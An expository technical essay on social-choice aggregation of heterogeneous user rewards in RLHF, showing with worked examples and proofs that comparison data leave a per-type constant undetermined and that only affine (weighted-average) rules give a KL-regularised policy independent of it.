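# Which ways of combining users' rewards give a well-defined alignment target

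## What comparisons reveal about a user's reward, and what they leave open

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. They later train it to give answers that people prefer, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, annotators pick the better of two answers to the same question. A statistical model uses many such choices to assign each answer a number, called a reward, and further training makes high-reward answers more likely.

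The method gets harder to interpret when annotators want different things. A model that serves millions of people still needs one objective, so developers have to combine many people's rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat this as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions.

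Developers could combine users' rewards in many ways, such as averaging them, maximising the reward of the worst-off group, or multiplying them together. These rules all treat each person's reward as a set of numbers, but choices between pairs of answers leave a constant in those numbers undetermined for each person. If a rule's recommendation changes with that constant, the alignment target depends on something nobody measured. The question is which rules avoid this, and under what conditions.

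### Prompts, policies and user types

Here x is a prompt, the text a user sends, and y is a response. A policy π, such as a language model, assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The reference policy π_ref is the model before alignment training. A user's reward function assigns a number r(x, y) to each response to a prompt, with higher numbers for responses the user values more.

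*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) lets the reward differ between people. Learning a separate reward function for each person would take an unrealistic amount of data, so the paper groups people into user types. Everyone of type u shares the reward function r(x, y; u), and there is no limit on how much different types can disagree.

Standard practice does not make this distinction. Developers fit one reward to everybody's choices. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that this treats differences between users as noise around a ranking they all supposedly share. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that it is then unclear whether the trained model satisfies users even on average. Like Shirali and colleagues, they start from a separate reward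 for each user.

Training a separate policy for each type of user is sometimes the right answer, but an operator often cannot tell which type of user wrote a prompt, so the policy cannot adapt to it. Shirali and colleagues add that an operator may want one policy even when it can tell users apart, because in some settings a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, readers might well give higher ratings to a medical chatbot that adjusted its account of vaccine risks to their prior opinions, but few hospitals would be willing to use it. These reasons don't rule out personalising tone or length, but they leave many cases in which one policy has to serve everyone.

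### How a reward turns into choices

Show a person of type u two responses to the same prompt. In the standard model, the person prefers y2 to y1 with probability

Pr(y2 preferred to y1; u) = σ( r(y2; u) − r(y1; u) ),

where σ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. (The prompt x is the same on both sides, so the notation can drop it.) The most common choice is the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring the better response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Each further unit of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

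Halpern and colleagues attribute the shape of σ to noise in human judgement. A person's impression of each response is its reward plus a random error, and the person picks the response with the higher impression. The distribution of the errors determines σ, and a Gumbel distribution produces the logistic curve.

A small example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally common user types, A and B, and three possible responses to one prompt, with these rewards:

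| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Type A users like response y1 best, type B users like y2 best, and both rank y3 second. Under Bradley-Terry, a type A user picks y1 over y3 with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881, y3 over y2 with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.953, and y1 over y2 with probability σ(5) ≈ 0.993. A type B user picks y2 over y3 with probability σ(5) ≈ 0.993, y3 over y1 with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731, and y2 over y1 with probability σ(6) ≈ 0.998. Even with unlimited comparisons, each labeled with the annotator's type, we could learn only these six probabilities. Without the labels, we would learn much less.

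### The constant that drops out

Add 10 to each of A's rewards, so that they become 16, 11 and 14. The gaps between them are still 2, 3 and 5, and so A's three probabilities are exactly what they were. The same happens with any constant c, because

[r(y2; u) + c] − [r(y1; u) + c] = r(y2; u) − r(y1; u).

Such a constant is called a shift, and it can take a different value c(x, u) for every prompt x and type u. It can vary with the prompt because each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt. Annotators could in principle compare responses to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends for other reasons. Those comparisons would force a type's shift to be the same for every prompt, but one shift per type would remain undetermined, because each annotator uses only their own reward and never weighs it against anyone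 else's.

Here are the original rewards with two shifted versions. Every row predicts the same six probabilities.

| Version | A's rewards for y1, y2, y3 | B's rewards for y1, y2, y3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 1, 4 | 3, 9, 4 |
| A shifted by 10 | 16, 11, 14 | 3, 9, 4 |
| B shifted by 10 | 6, 1, 4 | 13, 19, 14 |

A set of reward functions is a consistent reward if it predicts exactly the observed probabilities, so all three rows are consistent. Yet A's reward is higher than B's for every response in the second row and lower for every response in the third. "A is better off than B with y1" may be a meaningful claim, but comparisons provide no evidence for or against it. This ambiguity comes from shifts that differ between types. A common shift, which adds the same constant to every type's reward, would not change the difference between A's and B's rewards.

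Statisticians have long known about the constant and usually fix it by convention. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses almost the same set-up as Shirali and colleagues, with clusters of users instead of types, and shifts each cluster's scores to sum to zero. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that because pairwise data identify only reward differences, researchers generally either impose a normalisation or interpret the reward only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

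Adding a constant to all of a reward function's values for a given prompt leaves its comparisons unchanged. This is harmless for a single reward function, but it can matter when several are combined into one score. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes the problem for ensembles, groups of reward models whose outputs a developer combines. Each model may settle on a different constant for the same prompt, and some ways of combining the outputs then stop making sense. The paper adds a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. This makes the rewards determinate, but if the models represented different people, it would give no reason to think that zero means the same thing to A as it does to B.

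### What the comparisons do settle

Apart from the shift, the comparisons leave nothing open, at least under assumptions that deserve some scrutiny. If σ is strictly increasing, it has an inverse, and each probability p gives back the reward gap behind it:

r(y2; u) − r(y1; u) = σ⁻¹(p), which for Bradley-Terry is log( p / (1 − p) ).

A choice probability of 0.881 gives a reward gap of 2. If two reward functions r and r′ both fit the choices of type u, they must have the same gap between every pair of responses, so r′(y; u) − r(y; u) is the same number, called a shift, for every y. Any other change to the rewards would change the choice probabilities. For example, doubling A's rewards to 12, 2 and 8 keeps A's order of preference but raises the probability of picking y1 over y3 from 0.881 to 0.982.

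The argument requires σ to be strictly increasing. Shirali and colleagues assume only that σ is non-decreasing, which is slightly too weak, because a flat stretch in σ would assign the same probability to gaps of different sizes. In the extreme case, an annotator picks the response with the higher reward every time, and those choices give the order of the responses but no information about the gaps. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that noisy comparisons can therefore be more informative than noiseless ones, because an observer can infer how close two options were from how often people err. They also warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

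The analyst also has to know σ, and this is the assumption most open to doubt. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who attend to some pairs more closely than others and who lean by default towards one of the two responses. If the analyst knows neither the attention nor the defaults, any reward function fits any set of choice probabilities, because the defaults can be chosen to account for whatever the rewards don't explain. The comparisons then don't determine even the order of the responses, and more data of the same kind will not help. The theorem that comparisons fix the reward up to a constant is therefore only as reliable as the model of human choice it assumes.

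A last condition is that all types share the same σ, so that one unit of reward means the same change in odds for A as for B. If one type answers more erratically, the scale of its reward is unknown as well as its constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a version of this for a model in which the noise level is also learned.

In practice, the comparisons must also link all the responses, directly or through a chain. If annotators only compare poems with poems and essays with essays, the rewards are known only up to a separate constant for each group. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the standard condition for a finite list of items, which is that the graph of comparisons be strongly connected. Large gaps are also hard to measure. Type B chooses y1 over y2 about 25 times in 10,000 with a gap of 6, and would do so about 9 times in 10,000 with a gap of 7, so telling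 the two gaps apart takes many annotators.

Other kinds of feedback can fix the constant. *Poolwise* (2026) notes that a model trained on ratings is penalized for drifting from the average rating for a prompt, so its reward level is no longer arbitrary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* fixes the constant by asking whether a response meets each of two fixed quality thresholds. It is still hard to tell whether two people's "seven out of ten" means the same level of satisfaction. Standard RLHF, however, collects comparisons, which leave the constant undetermined.

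### The trained policy ignores the constant too

For a single user type, the missing constant turns out not to matter. After learning a reward, developers usually look for the policy that maximises, for each prompt,

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the expectation is over responses drawn from π. This is the KL-regularised objective. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, under π, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart, and β > 0 sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for the penalty: the learned reward is accurate only for text that resembles what the reference policy produces, and without a penalty the model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

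The best policy has a simple closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*.

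A shift has no effect on this policy. Adding c to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c/β), and the factor cancels. The odds between two responses make the same point:

π*(y2|x) / π*(y1|x) = [ π_ref(y2|x) / π_ref(y1|x) ] · exp( (r(x, y2) − r(x, y1))/β ).

A user's rewards affect the optimal policy only through the differences between them. Suppose a developer trains for type A alone, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability. The optimal policy chooses y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 0.876, 0.006 and 0.118, whether A's rewards are 6, 1 and 4 or 16, 11 and 14. At β = 2 the policy stays closer to the reference, with probabilities of roughly 0.69, 0.06 and 0.25, and is again the same for both sets of rewards.

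The logarithmic formula also lets anyone who knows π*, π_ref and β recover the reward, except for the term β · log Z(x), which is the same for all responses to a prompt. So if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, two rewards lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by a constant for each prompt.

In Skalse and colleagues' general framing, a data source leaves some set of rewards indistinguishable, and an application tolerates this ambiguity if every reward in the set leads to the same output. With only one user type, comparisons determine the reward up to a constant that does not affect the policy, so choosing a policy tolerates all of the ambiguity.

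### Two senses of "well-defined"

With several types of user, comparisons determine each type's reward only up to its own additive constant. The policy stays the same only if these constants shift the combined reward by a single constant. Whether they do depends on how the developer combines the rewards.

An aggregation rule takes the reward functions of all types and returns one combined reward function R. A rule is pointwise if R(y) depends only on the types' rewards for y, so that R(y) = f( r(y; A), r(y; B) ) for some fixed function f. In the example, a pointwise rule can use only the rewards 6 and 3 to score y1. A rule that first subtracts each type's average reward over the three responses is not pointwise, because the score of y1 then also depends on A's and B's rewards for y2 and y3.

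Shirali and colleagues call an alignment problem well-defined if every consistent reward yields the same optimal policy. Their formal proposition uses a weaker condition, that the combined reward puts the responses in the same order for every consistent reward. A rule is policy-invariant if it gives the same KL-regularised optimal policy for every consistent reward, and ranking-invariant if it meets that weaker condition.

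Every policy-invariant rule is also ranking-invariant, because the policy determines the combined reward up to a constant, and adding a constant does not change the order. The converse is false. Suppose one consistent reward leads to combined scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three responses, and another leads to 4, 2 and 0. The order is the same, but with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the top response has a probability of about 0.67 under the first set of scores and about 0.87 under the second.

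Which property a developer needs depends on how the combined reward will be used. Some systems sample a batch of responses and return the one with the highest score, a method that Rafailov and colleagues use as a baseline and call "Best of N". This method needs only the order of the scores. Training with the KL penalty also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, so it needs policy-invariance.

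When the logistic model holds and every response has nonzero probability under the reference policy, policy-invariance can be checked without a training run. A rule is policy-invariant if adding any constant to each type's rewards, not necessarily the same one for every type, always changes R by the same amount for every response to a given prompt. The three versions of the example provide a quick first test, which a rule fails if its combined scores in any two rows differ by anything other than a constant.

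## The weighted average, the only pointwise rule that fixes the policy

Averaging passes this test. The two types' average rewards for y1, y2 and y3 are 4.5, 5 and 4 in the original version of the example, and 9.5, 10 and 9 in both shifted versions. Every score rises by 5, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the policy. Most other formulas fail. If a developer squares the rewards before adding them, the scores are 45, 82 and 32 in the original version, but 265, 202 and 212 when A's rewards are shifted by 10. Response y2 falls from first place to last, although nobody's choices have changed.

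Shirali and colleagues argue that only one family of pointwise rules avoids this problem. According to Proposition 3.1 of their paper, which came out in February 2025 and appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year, a well-defined pointwise rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. For two types, this means

f(r_A, r_B) = b + w_A · r_A + w_B · r_B,

where r_A and r_B are the two types' rewards for a response, and b, w_A and w_B are fixed numbers. Each further type adds one more term of the same kind. The plain average has b = 0 and both weights equal to 1/2. Taking the lowest reward, or multiplying the rewards together, does not have this form, and the paper names both as rules that the proposition excludes.

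The published proposition assumes only ranking-invariance, which is slightly too weak, because the cube of a weighted average also satisfies it. The conclusion does follow from policy-invariance.

### From equal policies to a weighted sum

For any two responses, let r1 be the list of all types' rewards for the first and r2 the list for the second. In the example, r1 = (6, 3) for y1 and r2 = (1, 9) for y2. Let c be a list of shifts, one for each type, so c = (10, 0) adds 10 to A's rewards and leaves B's unchanged. After the shifts, the combined rewards of the two responses are f(r1 + c) and f(r2 + c).

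Since the optimal policy depends only on gaps between combined rewards, it stays the same only if the shifts leave the gap between these two unchanged:

f(r2 + c) − f(r1 + c) = f(r2) − f(r1).

This has to hold for every list of shifts c, because comparisons don't determine c. It also has to hold for all lists r1 and r2, because a developer picks the rule before knowing what users want.

Now let r1 be a list of zeros and write r for r2. The equation becomes

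f(r + c) − f(c) = f(r) − f(0).

Define g(r) = f(r) − f(0), which is the combined reward of a response minus the combined reward of a response that every type scores at zero. Adding f(c) − f(0) to both sides of the last equation gives

g(r + c) = g(r) + g(c).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and mathematicians call a function that satisfies it additive. The requirement is strong because the equation treats c and r alike, even though c was introduced as a list of meaningless constants and r as a list of actual rewards.

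An additive function of several rewards splits into separate functions of each one. The list (a, b) is the sum of (a, 0) and (0, b), so

g(a, b) = g(a, 0) + g(0, b) = g_A(a) + g_B(b),

where g_A and g_B are just names for the two parts. The effect of A's reward on the combined score therefore cannot depend on B's reward. This already excludes any rule that counts A's gains for more when B is doing well.

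Each part is additive too. So g_A(2) is twice g_A(1), and g_A(1/2) is half of it, because two halves have to add up to g_A(1). The same reasoning gives g_A(q) = q · g_A(1) for every fraction q, positive or negative. If f is continuous, the formula extends from fractions to all real numbers, and other mild conditions would also do, such as f never falling when a type's reward rises. Writing w_A for g_A(1) and w_B for g_B(1), we get

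f(a, b) = f(0, 0) + w_A · a + w_B · b,

which is the affine form, with b = f(0, 0) as its constant.

The last step excludes rules with diminishing returns, such as adding up the square roots of the rewards. These rules express the common view that a gain matters more to someone who has little. They make the value of one more unit for A depend on how much A already has, and we cannot tell from comparisons whether A is moving from 1 to 2 or from 11 to 12.

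### Every affine rule passes

The converse takes one line. If the shifts are c(x, A) and c(x, B), an affine rule's combined reward changes by

w_A · c(x, A) + w_B · c(x, B).

Nothing in this expression depends on the response, so the policy stays the same.

Affine rules work because they compare responses using only the gaps between rewards, which we can learn from the comparisons, and not the reward levels. Under an affine rule, the combined gap between two responses is the weighted sum of the types' own gaps. For example, suppose type A loses 5 when the model gives y2 instead of y1, and type B gains 6. With equal weights, the combined gap is (−5 + 6)/2 = 0.5 in favour of y2.

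With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the averages 4.5, 5 and 4 give probabilities of about 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19 for y1, y2 and y3. Adding 10 to all of A's rewards and subtracting 300 from all of B's would lower every average by 145 and leave these probabilities unchanged.

The same policy can be built from the policies that would be best for each type alone. From the earlier calculation, A's best policy has probabilities of 0.876, 0.006 and 0.118, and B's has 0.002, 0.991 and 0.007. Multiplying the two probabilities for each response, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to sum to one gives 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19 again. Unequal weights that sum to one replace the square root as exponents. A shift in either type's rewards cannot affect the result, because it does not change that type's best policy. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization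 and Preference Aggregation*, prove a related equivalence between combining people's rewards and combining the probabilities they would assign to different answers.

### Many different weights pass

The proposition limits the choice to affine rules. The constant b has no effect on the policy, so only the weights remain to be chosen. Here are five pairs of weights with the scores and policies they produce, again with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

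| Weights on A and B | Scores of y1, y2, y3 | Probabilities of y1, y2, y3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.5, 5, 4 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 4.8, 4.2, 4 | 0.50, 0.27, 0.22 |
| 1 and 0 | 6, 1, 4 | 0.88, 0.01, 0.12 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 7.5, −3, 4 | 0.97, 0.00, 0.03 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

All five rules are policy-invariant, but a well-defined target can still be terrible. The third rule gives type B no weight, the fourth counts B's satisfaction against a policy, and the fifth returns the reference policy regardless of what anyone wants.

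A small change in the weights can change the top response, which switches from y2 to y1 once A's share of the total weight passes 6/11, or about 0.55. Response y3, which both types rank second, never has the highest weighted average with non-negative weights unless both are zero. A model that gave y1 60% of the time and y2 40% of the time would provide an expected reward of 4 to A and 5.4 to B, while y3 provides 4 to each.

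The overall size of the weights also matters, but only in combination with β. Adding the rewards instead of averaging them doubles every gap, which has the same effect on the policy as halving β and changes the probabilities to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. With a million users, a plain sum would make the KL penalty negligible unless the developer also raised β, so it is convenient to make the weights sum to one and use β alone to set the strength of the penalty.

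The proof applies to each prompt separately, so if a developer allows a separate rule for each prompt, every rule must be affine, but the weights can differ between prompts. For example, a hospital might give nurses' rewards more weight on questions about dosage than on questions about visiting hours. The developer would have to choose those weights without using the levels of anyone's reward.

### Unanimity and equal treatment

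Two further principles narrow the choice. The first is unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle. If every type gives one response a higher reward than another, its combined reward should be higher too. This excludes negative weights. Suppose B's weight is negative, and A likes a response slightly more than the alternative while B likes it far more. B's large gain lowers the combined reward by more than A's small gain raises it, so the response loses even though both types prefer it. Unanimity also excludes setting all the weights to zero, because then every response gets the same combined reward.

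In the running example, the two types disagree about every pair of responses, so the conflict with unanimity appears only when the model randomises. If it gives y1 with probability 0.65 and y2 with probability 0.35, the expected reward is 4.25 for A and 5.1 for B, both more than the 4 that each type gets from y3. But with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, this mixture scores about 3.8, less than y3's 4.

Unanimity in this form still allows a developer to give one type zero weight. A stricter version requires the combined reward to rise whenever at least one type gains and no type loses. This makes every weight positive, because a type with zero weight could gain without changing the combined reward. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) studies combined objectives that are only approximately weighted sums. In that case, a correspondingly relaxed version of the stricter principle does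 not guarantee positive weights, so the paper adds another condition.

The second principle is equal treatment: if two people swap reward functions, the combined reward should stay the same. Here it helps to apply the proposition to individual people instead of types. Each person i then has a weight w_i, and swapping persons i and j leaves the score unchanged only if

w_i · r_i + w_j · r_j = w_i · r_j + w_j · r_i,

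which simplifies to (w_i − w_j)(r_i − r_j) = 0. Since the two people may have different rewards, their weights have to be equal. A type's total weight is then proportional to the number of people in it, and if the weights sum to one, it equals the type's share of the population. Principles like these are common in work on reward aggregation. Park and colleagues start from six axioms of social choice theory, which include symmetry between people and monotonicity, the requirement that raising someone's reward should not lower the combined one.

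Weighting types equally differs from weighting people equally. The two give the same weights in the example because A and B are equally common. If 90% of users belonged to type A, weighting people equally, by population share, would give scores of 5.7, 1.8 and 4 and favour y1, while weighting types equally would still favour y2. Weighting types equally also makes the result depend on how an analyst draws the groups. Splitting B into two groups with identical rewards would raise its total weight from a half to two thirds, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Population shares avoid this problem, but they require a decision about which population to use, since the people who label training data may differ from the people who later use the model.

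Counting people equally is also different from majority rule. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, everyone values response y1 at 0.5. Response y2 is slightly better for 90% of people, who value it at 1, but offensive to the other 10%, who value it at −10. The average reward is 0.5 for y1 and −0.1 for y2, so y1 ranks higher even though most people prefer y2.

This outcome depends on comparing how strongly different people feel. The average requires A's unit of reward to be worth the same as B's, though it doesn't require knowing whether A is better off than B. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, adopt average utility as their target and state that it needs some measure of intensity. They propose using how long people take to choose, because in their model a stronger preference leads to a faster decision. In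 the standard model, the unit comes from how consistently people choose, and one could reasonably doubt that a person who chooses more consistently also cares more.

### Should everyone count equally?

Shirali and colleagues recommend the plain average across the population because any other affine rule "would weigh people unequally, which requires strong justifications and is rare in practice." In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the average reward is the best way to align one policy to a varied population. The proposition alone supports only the affine family. Choosing the average from that family is a moral judgement about equal treatment, although a widely shared one.

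Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) make the same judgement in *The Sign Estimator*, calling the population average a canonical measure of social welfare and citing a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi in support.

Unequal weights may not be rare in practice, because developers can apply them without meaning to. Aouad and colleagues study standard RLHF when it fits one reward function to a mixed population. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. Up to an overall scale, the fitted reward is then a weighted average of people's rewards, and a person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Someone whose choices are close to coin flips therefore counts for much more than someone with firm preferences. For a single comparison, the variance is about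 0.197 with a reward gap of 1 and about 0.0025 with a gap of 6, roughly 80 times smaller. Because the weights depend on people's own reward gaps, this is not an affine rule with fixed weights. Still, a developer who wants everyone to count equally cannot assume that standard training will do it.

Some researchers also choose unequal weights deliberately. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and must use an AI simulator's guesses for the rest. The simulator predicts some people better than others, so the developer must decide whose preferences to ask about. The paper defines a person's utility as the accuracy of the labels that represent them and maximises a weighted total of these utilities, in which members of a designated group can have a higher weight than everyone else. One experimental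 setting doubles the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people.

Ding and colleagues also prove a result that gives developers a reason they might want this. Suppose each group needs some minimum average utility, and some allocation of the budget would meet every group's minimum. Maximising the unweighted average can still leave one group arbitrarily far below its minimum. But there are positive weights, equal within each group, for which at least one allocation that maximises the weighted average meets every minimum.

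That argument is about allocating labels and doesn't carry over directly to rewards for responses. Label accuracy has a natural zero and a common unit, so a minimum for each group has a clear meaning. A requirement that B's reward be at least 4 has no such meaning when the reward comes from comparisons, because adding 10 to all of B's rewards would satisfy it without making any B user happier. A developer can still use unequal weights, but needs a reason that doesn't depend on reward levels.

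Shirali and colleagues describe the choice of aggregation as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people to address inequality. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats population weighting and equal weighting as expressing different moral priorities, and suggests that high-stakes uses may call for public participation or institutional approval of the rule.

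An affine rule can favour disadvantaged people only if the developer identifies them without comparing rewards. For example, it could give a higher weight to users with low incomes or to speakers of languages that the model handles badly. It could not give a higher weight to whichever type has the lower reward for a response. In the original version of the example, that type is B for y1 and A for y2. After 10 is added to A's rewards, it is B for every response, so the extra weight would depend on a constant that nobody has measured.

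## Non-affine rules that pass when a condition is dropped

The argument that only affine rules are well-defined relies on three conditions, and some non-affine rules pass if any one of them is dropped. First, every shift must preserve the KL-regularised policy, not just the order of the responses. Second, the rule must be mildly regular, for example continuous. Third, users' rewards must be free to vary, so that the rule has to handle every combination of values.

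### The exponential of the average

Suppose a developer scores each response by the exponential of its average reward:

R(y) = exp( (r(y; A) + r(y; B))/2 ).

The exponential function always increases, so this score ranks responses exactly as the average does, whatever the shifts. The rule is therefore ranking-invariant but not affine. The four rows below show its effect on the running example, with β = 1, a uniform reference policy and consistent rewards.

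| Rewards | Scores of y1, y2, y3 | Probabilities of y1, y2, y3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0, 148.4, 54.6 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| Both types lowered by 4 | 1.65, 2.72, 1.00 | 0.23, 0.66, 0.12 |
| Both types lowered by 5 | 0.61, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.31, 0.45, 0.24 |
| Both types lowered by 10 | 0.004, 0.007, 0.002 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The ranking is always y2, y1, y3, but the policy ranges from giving y2 almost every time to barely differing from the reference policy. Adding t to the average multiplies every score by e^t, which has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by e^t. If a developer trained on these scores, the strength of the KL penalty would depend on an unmeasured constant. A system that samples several responses and returns the one with the highest score would behave identically in all four rows.

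Like the cube of the average, the exponential rule is a counterexample to the proposition by Shirali and colleagues, which assumes only ranking-invariance. The gap is in one step of the proof in the February 2025 version of the paper. The proof notes that f(r + c) must rank the responses in the same way for every list of shifts c. It then claims that this is possible only if there is a function ψ with

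f(r2 + c) − f(r1 + c) = ψ(r2 − r1).

For the exponential rule, the left side equals e^m(c) · (e^m(r2) − e^m(r1)), where m(r) is the average of a list r. Its sign doesn't depend on c, but its size does. A fixed ranking only ensures that the sign is fixed, so it isn't enough to satisfy the equation, which also requires a fixed size.

Under policy-invariance, the combined gaps cannot change with c, so the equation holds and the rest of the proof goes through.

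### What a fixed ranking does imply

Ranking-invariance is still a strong condition. If f is continuous, it must be either constant or an increasing function h of a weighted sum:

f(r_A, r_B) = h( w_A · r_A + w_B · r_B ).

For the exponential of the average, h is the exponential function and both weights are 1/2. The proof works for any number of types.

Subtracting r1 from two lists of rewards, r1 and r2, is a shift, so it doesn't change their order. Therefore f(r2) ≥ f(r1) exactly when f(r2 − r1) ≥ f(0). Let P be the set of all lists d with f(d) ≥ f(0), which are the differences that count as an improvement or a tie under the rule. P determines how the rule ranks any two responses. Four facts about P determine its shape.

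- For every d, P contains d or −d. If d is not in P, then f(d) < f(0), and subtracting d from both lists gives f(0) < f(−d).
- If P contains d and e, it contains d + e. Adding e to both lists in f(d) ≥ f(0) gives f(d + e) ≥ f(e), and f(e) ≥ f(0).
- If P contains d, it contains every positive fraction of d. Suppose d/2 were outside P, so that f(d/2) < f(0). Adding d/2 to both lists would give f(d) < f(d/2) < f(0), which contradicts the assumption that d is in P. The same argument works for thirds, quarters and so on, and adding copies together gives the remaining fractions.
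- P contains the limit of any sequence of its members, because f is continuous. The previous fact therefore extends from fractions to all positive multiples.

A set with the last three properties is a closed convex cone. Unless it is the whole space, it lies on one side of a flat boundary through zero, so there are weights w, not all zero, such that the weighted sum w · d is at least zero for every d in P.

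P also contains everything on that side. If w · d > 0, then −d has a negative weighted sum and is outside P, so d is in P. Lists with w · d = 0 are limits of lists with positive weighted sums, so they belong to P too. Hence f(r2) ≥ f(r1) exactly when r2 has at least as large a weighted sum as r1, so f depends only on the weighted sum and increases with it. If P is the whole space, no list ever scores higher than another, so f is constant.

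With two types, P is half of a plane. Under equal weights, its boundary is the line where A's loss equals B's gain. The gap from y1 to y2 is (−5, 6), which is inside P, so y2 beats y1. The gap from y1 to y3 is (−2, 1), which is outside P, so y1 beats y3.

The two rules that the paper names as excluded, taking the lowest reward and multiplying the rewards, remain excluded despite the slip in the proposition, because they fail even the weaker test of being an increasing function of a weighted sum. For the reward pairs (0, 0), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5), the lowest rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the products are 0, 0, 0 and 25. If either rule passed the test, the three zeros would force both weights to be zero, and the fourth score would also be zero.

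Some rankings pass the test but have no numerical score. For example, a developer might rank responses by the reward of type A, perhaps a panel of safety reviewers, and use B's reward only to break ties. Shifts never change this order, but no function f can represent it. For every value a of A's reward, f(a, 1) would have to exceed f(a, 0), and the interval between them would contain at least one fraction. The intervals for different values of a would not overlap, so each would need its own fraction. This would require at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there are fewer. If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, however, the weighted sum 11 · r_A + r_B represents the ranking.

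### Comparing models by their average score

A developer may also want to compare two finished models by their average combined reward. This requires more than ranking single responses, because each model produces a mixture of responses.

Suppose one model always gives y1, and another gives y2 or y3 with equal probability. Under the cube of the average, the first model scores 91.1 and the second 94.5. If both types' rewards are lowered by 5, the scores become −0.125 and −0.5, which reverses the ranking. The rule therefore can't rank these two models reliably, even though its ranking of y1, y2 and y3 never changes.

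The exponential of the average can. It scores the models 90.0 and 101.5 on the original rewards, and 0.61 and 0.68 after the same change. The change shrinks every score by the same factor, so the second model stays ahead.

Apart from weighted sums, exponentials are the only smooth rules with this property. For the order of all mixtures to survive a shift, the shift may only stretch the scores and move them up or down together. If s is the weighted sum and the shift adds t to it, this means

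h(s + t) = a(t) · h(s) + b(t), with a(t) > 0.

Differentiating with respect to s gives h′(s + t) = a(t) · h′(s). The slope of h must therefore grow or shrink by the same factor over every step of length t, so the slope is either constant or exponential. In the economics of risk, these functions describe someone whose attitude to a fixed gamble doesn't depend on their wealth.

The KL penalty excludes the exponentials because it doesn't scale with the combined reward, so doubling all the scores without changing β produces a different policy. To keep the policy fixed, a(t) has to equal 1 for every t, so the slope of h is constant and the rule is affine.

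### Additive rules that are not weighted sums

If a rule fixes the policy, then by the previous section it is the sum of a constant, an additive function of A's reward and an additive function of B's reward. An additive function g satisfies g(q) = q · g(1) for every rational number q, but additivity alone doesn't determine g(√2).

In 1905 Georg Hamel showed that g(√2) can be anything. He used a set of real numbers, now called a Hamel basis, from which every real number can be built in exactly one way by multiplying finitely many members by fractions and adding the results. We can choose a basis that includes 1 and √2, and let g(x) be the fraction that multiplies 1 when we build x. Then g(3 + 2√2) = 3 and g(√2) = 0. Adding two numbers adds their fractions, so g is additive. But g(x) is not a constant multiple of x, because g(1) = 1 would then require g(√2) = √2.

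The rule that combines rewards as (g(r_A) + g(r_B))/2 is policy-invariant. For fractions, including the whole numbers in the running example, g(x) = x, so the scores are 4.5, 5 and 4, the same as for the average. Adding √2 to all of A's rewards leaves every score unchanged, and adding 10 raises every score by 5.

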